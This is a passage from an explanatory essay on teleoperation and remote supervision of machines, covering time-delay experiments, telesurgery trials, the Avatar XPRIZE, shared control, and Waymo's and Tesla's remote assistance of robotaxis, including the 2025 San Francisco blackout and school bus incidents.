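In 1965 William Ferrell, an engineer who worked with Thomas Sheridan at MIT, published experiments on what people do when a remote arm responds late. His operators used an arm that could move in two directions and grasp, with delays of up to about three seconds. They all soon began to make a short movement, stop, and wait to see where the arm had ended up before moving again.

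Steering continuously would have been worse. Suppose a gripper on the Moon is moving towards a rock at 5 centimetres a second. A radio signal takes about 2.56 seconds to make the round trip, so if the operator sends "stop" on seeing the gripper reach the rock, the gripper stops nearly 13 centimetres past it. If the operator then steers back at the same speed, the gripper overshoots on the other side.

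Ferrell found that the number of moves depended on how difficult the task was, and not on how long the delay was. That makes it possible to estimate how long a job will take:

total time = time without delay + number of waits × (round-trip delay + reaction time)

The table applies this to a job that needs 20 corrective moves. It leaves out reaction time and equipment delay, so the real figures would be higher.

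| Link | Shortest round trip | 20 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre halfway round the Earth | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Satellite in geostationary orbit | 0.48 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Radio to the Moon | 2.56 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Radio to Mars at its closest | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| Radio to Mars at its farthest | 45 minutes | 15 hours |

With the shortest of these delays, people can often keep moving and correct themselves as they go. On the Moon, moving, then waiting to see the result, is tedious but practical. On Mars, a job that takes a minute by hand could take all day.

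An operator who moves and waits still chooses every movement, so the operator can count as the one acting under all three views. But the exchange between operator and arm is no longer continuous. Continuous exchange made Goertz's manipulator such a good candidate for being part of its operator, and the presence view also requires it.

### Touch that arrives late

Delayed force feedback is harder for an operator to deal with than a delayed image. The operator can wait for the image without harm, but the force pushes the operator's hand whether or not they are ready.

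Suppose an operator moves a force-feedback handle right and left once a second, and the remote arm touches a wall on the right. With no delay, the wall's resistance pushes the handle left while the hand is moving right, which slows the hand. If the resistance arrives half a second late, the hand is already moving left, and the push speeds it up. The hand then swings further, so the arm hits the wall harder on the next swing and the operator gets a stronger push back.

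Phase lag is how far the response to a repeated movement falls behind the movement itself. The lag caused by a delay, in cycles, is the movement's frequency times the delay. At 1 hertz (one cycle a second), a half-second delay adds half a cycle (180 degrees), so a force that should oppose the movement pushes in the same direction instead. The shaking grows if that force causes a bigger movement than the one that produced it.

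Longer delays cause trouble at lower frequencies. A delay of 50 milliseconds adds 180 degrees of phase lag at 10 hertz, which is faster than people usually move their hands on purpose, although a sharp knock contains vibrations that fast. The Moon's delay adds the same lag at about 0.2 hertz, or one swing every five seconds.

Engineers can stop the shaking by sending back less force, filtering out quick changes or adding artificial friction to the handle, but all of these make touch less faithful. A steel wall should push back hard as soon as the gripper presses on it, but a strong, sudden response makes the loop unstable. In a simple model, the greatest stiffness an operator can feel before the shaking starts is inversely proportional to the delay, so with ten times the delay, the hardest surface feels a tenth as stiff.

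Since the late 1980s engineers have also designed links that never return more energy than the operator put in. These remain stable at any constant delay, but the handle feels heavier or springier as the delay grows. Engineers can instead present the force as a colour or a sound, which cannot push the hand, but the operator then has to interpret the signal. Goertz's operators didn't face this choice, because metal tapes carry a push across a room almost instantly.

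### Operating on patients from another city

Surgeons need fine control, and a patient can die if they lose it. On 7 September 2001 Jacques Marescaux, in New York, removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg, more than 6,000 kilometres away. He worked over dedicated fibre-optic lines and saw the result of each movement about 155 milliseconds after making it. A surgeon in Hamilton, Canada, later used a public network to take part in more than 20 operations in North Bay, 400 kilometres away.

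These operations proved that remote surgery was possible, but not that it was as good as local surgery. Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, reported a multi-hospital trial with no comparison group. The first randomised trial in patients came out in January 2026. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery.

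Each patient needed either the prostate or a kidney tumour removed. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres from their patients and worked over dedicated lines. The average round-trip network delay was 20.1 to 47.5 milliseconds, depending on the route. A second console stood in the operating room so that a local surgeon could take over.

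An operation counted as a success if it went to plan, caused no obvious injury to large blood vessels or neighbouring organs, and needed no change of method or postponement because of a fault. A remote operation would have counted as a failure if a local surgeon had needed to finish it. Nine patients withdrew before surgery, mostly because they did not trust the Chinese-made robot or the remote technology. Among the remaining patients, all 32 remote operations and 30 of the 31 local ones succeeded. The hospital postponed the other local operation for three days because a piece of equipment had crushed one of the robot's cables.

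Blood loss, hospital stays and early recovery were similar in the two groups. Remote surgeons rated their workload lower, with a median score of 29 against 48 for local surgeons. Wang and colleagues think this may be because the surgeons knew which kind of operation they were doing.

The trial team aimed to show that remote surgery was not much worse, which they defined as a success rate no more than 10 percentage points lower. The results met that standard. They are weaker evidence about rare failures, because 32 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%. The surgical teams also judged success themselves, although they used criteria set in advance and kept videos of the operations.

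There is little other comparative evidence. *Remote Telesurgery Versus Local Minimally Invasive Surgery* (Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues, 2026) found only one comparison in living patients among 5,737 records from searches up to August 2025. That study, which was not randomised, covered 160 people with pelvic fractures. For half of them, specialists in Beijing planned where the screws should go and positioned the robot arm from 2,161 kilometres away. Surgeons in the operating room then inserted the guide pins and screws.

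The patients in the remote group lost less blood, but they also had a second team of experts. Local surgeons did the steps that depended most on touch, so the study doesn't show how well a surgeon can feel at that distance.

### Delay without distance

On Earth, much of the delay comes from the cameras, video compression and the robot's motors rather than from distance. *Early clinical experience with the Toumai robotic system in general surgery* describes a stomach operation over 15 kilometres in which the network's round trip took 32 milliseconds but the total delay was 226 milliseconds. A delay that long adds 180 degrees of phase lag at about 2.2 hertz, which is within the range of ordinary hand movements, so strong force feedback would be hard to keep stable.

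Surgeons who work mainly by sight seem able to cope with such delays. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists earlier operations with total delays from about 32 to 176 milliseconds. In 2020 surgeons did four kinds of operation on pigs about 3,000 kilometres away, with an average network delay of 264 milliseconds, and *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies* reports no complications. These animal operations are too few to show that this delay is safe for people.

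Hospitals elsewhere have started trying remote surgery. In 2026 The London Clinic linked a surgeon in London to a patient in Gibraltar, 2,400 kilometres away, with a delay that the hospital put at 48 milliseconds. In October ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) reported an operation between two hospitals in Florida. EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026) adds that the study behind it does not establish that the system is safe or effective.

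Remote surgery is good evidence for part of the presence view. The surgeons in Wang and colleagues' trial controlled the instruments closely enough to finish every operation, and it would be odd to say that somebody else had operated. But colleagues beside the patient could take over if needed. A surgeon working alone at a distance would have to handle every emergency through the robot, which the trial did not test.

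### Beginners in the final of the Avatar XPRIZE

Wang and colleagues' surgeons were experts. The organisers of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE wanted robots that a beginner could operate, so judges operated them in the final, held in Long Beach, California, in November 2022. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams had only 45 to 60 minutes to train a judge and could not help once the run began.

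Seventeen teams took part. The course simulated a mission on another planet and had ten tasks, which the judge had to complete in order within 25 minutes. A failed task ended the run.

1. Drive the robot to the mission control desk.
2. Introduce yourself to the mission commander, another judge, who was there in person.
3. Repeat the mission's goals back to the commander.
4. Operate a switch to open the station door.
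5. Travel to the next area.
6. Tell a full battery canister from the empty ones by its weight.
7. Put the full canister in a slot.
8. Drive through a narrow passage.
9. Use a drill to remove a door.
10. Reach behind a barrier, find a rough-textured rock by touch and take it out.

Each task was worth one point. The operator could award up to three more points for the experience, including how present they felt at the course, and the commander could award up to two, partly for how present the operator seemed. The top prize required completing all ten tasks.

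Four teams finished the course. The winner, NimbRo from the University of Bonn, took just under six minutes on its best run. After less than an hour of training, its judge could operate a two-armed robot well enough to use a power drill and recognise a rock by touch, which is strong evidence that the controls were easy to learn. However, the teams did have five months to practise with objects much like those on the course.

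The contest did little to test the effects of distance. The first guidelines required the operator to be at least 100 kilometres from the robot, but the organisers dropped that rule because 100 kilometres adds very little delay compared with Wi-Fi and high-definition video. The operators worked in the same building as the robots.

### How the winner's robot handled touch and sight

In *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition*, Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) describe the winning design. The operator sat with each arm and hand in an exoskeleton, a jointed frame that moved the robot's arms and five-fingered hands and pushed back against the operator's wrists and fingers. Sensors also detected how rough a surface was and relayed this to the operator, who drove the robot's wheeled base with a foot control. The team assumed short distances, so its force-feedback controller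 did not have to handle long delays.

Most robot necks can only turn and tilt, but NimbRo put two cameras on a small robot arm that copied every movement of the operator's head, including leaning to one side. This let the operator look around an object that blocked the view. The cameras were as far apart as human eyes, which helped the operator judge depth.

The head arm took about 200 milliseconds to follow the operator. If the headset had shown the camera images directly, the view would have lagged behind every turn of the head and made the operator feel sick. The cameras therefore captured a much wider view than the operator needed. A computer projected each image onto the inside of an imaginary sphere, and the headset immediately showed the part of the sphere the operator had turned towards. This worked perfectly for turning the head, but leaning distorted the picture until the cameras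 caught up.

The team ran a small study of how much the moving head helped, with seven attempts in each condition. People took an average of 71 seconds to complete the task with the full range of head movement, 112 seconds when the head could only turn, and 158 seconds when the view was fixed. One attempt with the fixed view failed. A poor view can more than double the time a task takes, even without added delay.

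Many operators have a much poorer view. In the earlier DARPA Robotics Challenge, the organisers severely limited the data link for most tasks, so teams had little feedback. Software can fill some of the gaps. In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints*, Lin, Chen and Huang (2026) gave operators of a household robot a small map of nearby obstacles, which turned red when one came within 10 centimetres. Operators then rely on the software to detect obstacles, and may not see one that it misses.

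### A humanoid on a building site

Most workplaces are much less tidy than contests and operating rooms. *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, October 2026) reported a trial with a Unitree G1 humanoid on an active building site. The operator sat at a workstation wearing a headset that tracked their hands and turned the robot's camera. Foot pedals controlled the robot's walking, while software worked out the leg movements and kept it balanced.

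Two people operated the robot, one with experience of virtual reality and one without. Each tried two tasks ten times. In the first, the robot picked up a hand tool, walked about four metres and put the tool in a bin. In the second, it gripped a roller brush and had to cover at least 90% of a piece of paper with paint.

| | Tool transport | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 80% |
| Average time with the robot | 72 seconds | 149 seconds |
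| Average time by hand | 4 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Ratio | about 18 to 1 | about 3 to 1 |

Ali Pour and colleagues think carrying the tool was so much slower because the robot had to walk and reposition itself, while painting mostly involved standing still and moving an arm. The painting failures came mainly from a poor grip on the brush. Operators got no touch feedback, which the team wants to add. The robot's motors also overheated in long sessions.

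The averages are rough because there were only two operators, and practice mattered. The person with virtual reality experience took 62 seconds to carry the tool, and the beginner took 83. Painting a sheet of paper is also easier than painting a wall. But the slowdown is in line with older results. Goertz's manipulator made jobs six to ten times slower than working by hand, and the building-site results fall on either side of that range. The jobs were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that working through a machine still slows the work, even with better headsets and computers.

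An operator can work slowly and still be the one who acts. But slowness weakens Minsky's hope that people would notice no significant difference between mechanical hands and their own, because a person who needs 72 seconds to put away a trowel will notice the difference.

### When the link breaks

Surgical robots can usually stop and hold still when their operator's commands no longer arrive. *Early clinical experience with the Toumai robotic system in general surgery* describes 20 gallbladder operations. In one, a three-second interruption automatically put the robot on standby. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports five operations. A communication failure during one of them forced the team to switch to local control, but the patient had no complications from the switch.

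Stopping is not always safe. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a humanoid that freezes mid-step can fall over. Engineers therefore have to choose in advance what the machine will do on its own, even if they intend a person to control it all the time.

In war, an enemy may jam the link by transmitting noise on the frequencies a drone receives, which drowns out the operator's commands. A jammer near the target has an advantage, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If an attacking drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal arrives 400 times stronger. The operator is therefore most likely to lose control in the last few seconds, when precise steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when a drone flies low.

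Operators can hop between frequencies to make jamming harder. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have also flown drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them, much like Louis Brennan's wire-guided torpedo. The fibre is immune to radio jamming, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

The other answer is to put guidance on the drone. The operator selects a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on board follows the target's image and steers towards it. If the link then fails, the drone can finish the attack. Because the operator chose the target, this drone may still count as having a human in the loop under the American definition. But without the link, the operator cannot call off the attack if a civilian walks into view, or notice if the software loses the target and locks onto something similar.

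Drone makers add this guidance because a drone that depends on its operator to the end is useless wherever an enemy can jam the link between them. They do not need to believe that software is a better pilot. The guidance supports the temporary-stage view in one respect, since the machine takes over the final approach from the person. However, it takes over because the link can be jammed, not because it has learned everything the operator knows.

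### Drawing the arm before it moves

A predictive display hides delay by showing the operator an estimate of what the machine will do. Sheridan's group at MIT developed such displays in the 1980s. A computer models the remote arm and draws the arm's predicted position as an outline over the delayed video. The outline moves as soon as the operator moves the controls, and the real arm follows later. The operator can then make longer movements with confidence instead of stopping to wait after each short one.

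This works well while the arm moves through empty space, because the computer can calculate where the motors will take it. It works less well once the arm touches something. If the gripper nudges a loose rock, the rock may roll in a way the model did not predict, and the operator will not know until the real picture arrives.

NimbRo's sphere is similar to the predictive display but simpler, since it shows what the cameras should see after the head has turned. With both, the operator still chooses every movement, but bases those choices on a computer's estimate. An error in the model can lead the operator to choose a movement they would have avoided if they had seen the real scene.

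### Sharing the movement

Shared control goes further and lets the computer change the movement. A mild version is a speed limit. The operator of Lin and colleagues' household robot chooses where it goes, but the computer halves the speed of the wheeled base whenever an arm reaches out more than 70 centimetres or the body is raised too high, because the robot is then less stable.

In a stronger version, the computer estimates what the operator wants. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people used a game controller to pick items out of a box. An eye tracker on the monitor recorded where they were looking, and a computer used their gaze and steering direction to continually update the probability that they wanted each of six items.

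The computer then measured its own uncertainty, H, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the entropy of those probabilities, a standard measure of how spread out they are. It chose the robot's movements to keep a cost as low as possible. Leaving out the terms for rotation, the cost was:

H × (distance from where the operator is steering) + (1 − H) × (distance from the items, weighted by probability)

At the start, all six items are equally likely, so H is 1 and the robot follows the operator. If one item reaches a probability of 50% and the others have 10% each, H falls to about 0.84, and the operator still has most of the control. If one item reaches 90% and the others have 2% each, H is about 0.27, and the computer's guess has more influence than the operator's steering.

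Genua and colleagues compared the system with two other shared-control methods in an experiment with 20 people. Their system took at least 61% less time to retrieve an item than the other two and needed 60% less steering. They did not test plain teleoperation, so the experiment does not show how much time shared control saves over it.

The participants said they felt highly in control, even though they steered much less than with the other methods. The feeling is reasonable as long as the computer's prediction is correct, because the robot does what they want. A wrong prediction with a high probability is more of a problem, because the operator's steering has the least effect when that probability is highest. The operator can look and steer elsewhere until the probabilities change, but this can't work if what they want is not on the computer's list of six.

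Shared control helps with delay because the computer on the robot can make the last fine corrections without waiting for the operator. It also makes it harder to say who acted, because the operator chose the item, the computer calculated much of the path to it, and neither would have produced that movement alone.

### Setting goals instead of movements

Supervisory control is the most practical choice when delays are long. Ferrell and Sheridan argued for it in 1967, after Ferrell's experiments showed how much time operators lose by waiting. If the operator sends a goal instead of a movement, the computer on the machine can make all 20 corrections, and the operator waits only once, to see the result. On Mars at its farthest, that cuts the waiting from 15 hours to 45 minutes.

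Lenz and colleagues describe an experiment in which an astronaut on the International Space Station controlled a robot called Justin on Earth, as a rehearsal for controlling robots on a planet from orbit. The astronaut used a tablet, without a headset or exoskeleton, to start tasks that the robot then carried out by itself. Astronauts orbiting Mars could use the same method with much less delay than controllers on Earth would have. Robotaxis also rely on advice, partly because a car that controls its own movement can wait safely for an answer.

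The advantage depends on how well the machine can detect success and failure. In Brooks and Sheridan's early system, a force sensor could tell whether a nut had come off its bolt. It is harder to write a test for whether a rock is worth collecting, so scientists usually make that decision themselves. A supervisor who sends vague goals to a machine with poor judgement may lose more time to its mistakes than to moving and waiting.

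The presence view barely applies to such a supervisor, who sees an old picture and does not choose the movements. The extension view fits better, because the machine still works towards a goal that a person set and can change. But a person on Earth cannot quickly change what a machine on Mars is doing. If a rover there starts to slide into soft sand, its signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth, and a command to stop takes as long again to reach the rover. Until the command arrives, any attempt to get out of the sand depends on the rover's software.

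## Whether one person can control many machines

An operator who steers a machine from moment to moment can run only one at a time. An operator who sets goals or gives advice has time to spare for other machines. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can serve "fan-out", and a simple estimate of it is:

fan-out = (time a machine runs unaided + time it needs from a person) ÷ time it needs from a person

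A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs a minute of attention has a fan-out of 10. This is an upper limit, because if two robots need help in the same minute, one has to wait.

Robotaxis are a good test of how many machines one person can control. Thousands of them share a small remote staff, and a car that waits too long for help can block a street.

### How a car gets advice

When a Waymo car reaches unusually arranged cones at roadworks, it may send a remote agent a question about which lane they close, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D image of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the question. Usually the agent just answers, but in harder cases the agent can propose a path or ask the car to use a particular lane.

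Waymo's software controls the car throughout and can reject a remote agent's advice. In one of the company's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, also limits its remote staff to giving advice. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared them to the dispatchers who help human truck drivers. He was answering US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora designs its trucks to reach safety even if no remote staff respond, for example by pulling off the freeway.

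In its own reply to Markey, Waymo rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because no Waymo agent watches a particular car. The car's software sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on, and the company's system matches it with an available agent who has the right training. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent is then free to take other requests. Waymo said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

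A Waymo agent is therefore in the loop only when a car stays stopped until the agent answers. For the rest of the trip, no one is on the loop either, because no one is monitoring the car.

### Forty-three cars for each agent

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives staffing figures for 17 February 2026. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet had 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. From these figures:

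3,000 cars ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 cars per agent

4,000,000 miles ÷ (70 agents × 168 hours) ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour

By the same method, there were about 34 rides for each hour an agent worked. These figures are averages over a whole week, including hours when many of the cars were parked or charging.

The fleet has since grown. A Waymo recall in May 2026 covered 3,791 vehicles, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), and Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* later put the fleet at more than 3,800. Neither source gives a newer count of agents on duty. If there were still 70, there would be about 54 cars per agent, but Waymo may have hired more.

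Jalopnik also wrote that Waymo employs only 70 agents, but 70 is the number on duty at one time. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about four people each working 40 hours a week, so Waymo probably needs around 300 agents.

The median one-way latency was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Even at the longer latency, a round trip takes about half a second, which is short compared with the seconds an agent needs to look at the scene and reply. For advice of this kind, waiting for a free agent can add far more delay than distance does.

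### When the queue grows

Waymo has said only that advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, one agent can handle 120 requests an hour, and 70 agents can handle 8,400, or 2.8 per hour for each of the 3,000 cars. This limit depends heavily on how long each request takes.

| Time per request | Requests that 70 agents can clear in an hour | Requests per car per hour |
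|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25,200 | 8.4 |
| 30 seconds | 8,400 | 2.8 |
| 2 minutes | 2,100 | 0.7 |
| 10 minutes | 420 | 0.14 |

Above the limit, the queue keeps growing until requests slow down or more agents arrive. If every car sent a 30-second request every 10 minutes, the agents would receive 18,000 an hour and fall behind by 9,600 an hour. After 15 minutes, 2,400 requests would be waiting, and a car joining the queue would wait about 17 minutes. In practice, delays would start below the limit, because requests arrive in bunches and some agents are qualified to handle only certain kinds.

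Some jobs take much longer than 30 seconds. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a passenger who slept for nearly an hour after his six-minute trip ended. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Only about 3% of them led to a hospital trip, but dispatchers have to treat a call as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing.

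The ratio of 43 cars to one remote agent measures how many cars one person can advise, but it is a poor measure of how many people the service needs. Where a taxi driver could wake a sleeping passenger, Waymo uses a fraction of a remote agent's time and sometimes an ambulance crew. Waymo also relies on depot workers to clean and charge the cars, and robotaxi companies pay gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open.

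### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

However, the cars sometimes sent a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that the agents fell behind, and cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes.

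Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Fortune reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, so some probably stopped more than once.

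People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency crews handled at least two of them. SFCTA reports that at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

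The staff who answered Waymo's phones were overloaded too. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

The number of dark signals alone does not explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a 30-second request, 70 agents could have handled them all in 50 minutes. The requests more likely came in bursts, took much longer than 30 seconds, or reached only some of the agents. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to tell which.

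Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, suggested another cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who takes requests in order may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front does. Smith had seen robotaxi companies manage queues badly before, and warned that this could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. He also suggested that the cars may have rejected the agents' advice.

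Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble. He also worried that thousands of robotaxis might stop at once in an earthquake.

How many cars one agent can safely serve depends partly on what a car does while it waits. A car that has pulled over can wait 17 minutes without much harm, but one in the middle of a junction can't. Smith argues that this behavior should affect how engineers classify the car. Under the industry's scale of driving automation, a Level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help, while a Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. He says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not,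 is arguably Level 3.

Waymo has since changed the software. At the hearing in March 2026, its director of product management said the company could now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". A few people can then make one decision instead of answering thousands of separate requests. This raises fan-out far more than faster replies could, but a mistake in the instruction would affect every car that receives it.

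### What seven companies did not disclose

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published in March 2026 by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. The companies were Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

The capacity calculation doesn't include how often the cars actually request help. Waymo's staffing figures only limit how many requests its agents can answer. At 30 seconds a request, they could answer one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The true rate may be one every 3 miles or one every 300, and the cars would be far more independent in the second case.

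May Mobility replied that companies measure remote assistance in different ways, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. A regulator could solve this problem by defining what counts as a request. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time but gave no figures. Motional came closest to publishing a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This drop suggests that its software can now handle most of these obstacles without help, but the percentages don't show how many interactions remain.

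Markey's office also found that only Waymo uses agents overseas, and that those agents need a local driving licence instead of an American one. Companies reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. The office thought these delays could be dangerous, citing research that remote driving becomes risky at 300 milliseconds. That research is about people steering, but most of these companies' staff only advise. Nobody has established what delay is dangerous for advice, as the office acknowledged.

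Working conditions vary as well. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. No federal standard covers any of this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that Markey had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to investigate and was preparing a bill.

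### The agent who answered "No"

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office cited an incident in Austin, Texas, as a reason to doubt this.

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Texas at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so state law required traffic in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the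 bus, as did the car behind it. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. The agent was in Michigan, so the overseas staffing that the office criticised was not involved. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove on. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

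The car's ability to reject advice was little help here. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But this safeguard is weakest when the car most needs help, because the software has little basis for rejecting a person's answer to a question it could not resolve with confidence.

Waymo's software had also made this mistake without human advice. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove round a school bus in Atlanta. In the recall that followed, Waymo explained that a car could stop for a bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way (quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, 2025).

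Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the company had received 20 citations in Austin by 1 December. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when pupils get on and off buses, but the company refused.

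The NTSB later began investigating another Austin case, from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 6 November NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

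In the January case, the car stopped correctly and sent the right question, and it would probably have stayed put if the agent had said "Yes". The case shows that a person and a machine can fail together, but not that human advice makes the cars less safe, because nobody has published how often agents answer correctly.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars, but told Markey that they may do so only as a last resort. They can take over when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

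Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by Brad Munchen, counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. According to the written accounts, a remote operator was driving in five of them. In four of those, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over.

UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026), a summary of an article on the news site Electrek, also lists five crashes. In July 2025 an operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another hit a construction barrier there at 9 mph. The other three crashes involved a tree stump in Houston, a parked SUV in Dallas and a rubbish container in Austin. The last two happened at about 1 mph or less.

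Such cases are hard to find in the reports. According to Munchen, all five recorded Tesla's automated system as engaged, and two did not list a remote operator in the field for who was driving. Only the written accounts of those two crashes show that a person was in control. Munchen found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. This fits Waymo's statement that it doesn't drive its cars remotely, but the finding depends on the companies describing their crashes fully.

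It is hard to judge the risk of remote driving from five crashes because Tesla does not disclose how often its operators drive. The cars were also often in difficult spots when the operators took over. Tesla did not give its delay, but a car at 9 mph travels about 4 metres a second, so with a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds it would move 1.2 metres between sending a picture and receiving the operator's response, even if the operator reacted instantly.

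Remote driving also limits each operator to one car at a time, because an operator who is easing a car out of an alley can't answer another car's request. A company whose cars often need remote driving will need many more operators than a company whose cars need only advice.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle with the work that automation leaves them. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, who had to watch the machinery and take over when it failed.

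Monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails are both harder than they look. People cannot watch a screen closely for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators need them when something has already gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Operators also need a mental picture of what the plant has been doing, and Bainbridge noted that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. She also argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators step in so rarely.

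Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this in an experiment published in 1995, in which people chose routes for car journeys with the help of a computer program. The program's role ranged from no automation, through various levels of suggestion, to making the choice. The program then failed, and people had to choose for themselves.

People who had worked with automation took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked without it. They had noticed much the same information but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller when people had made more of the decision themselves. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from actively solving a problem to passively following a solution they were given.

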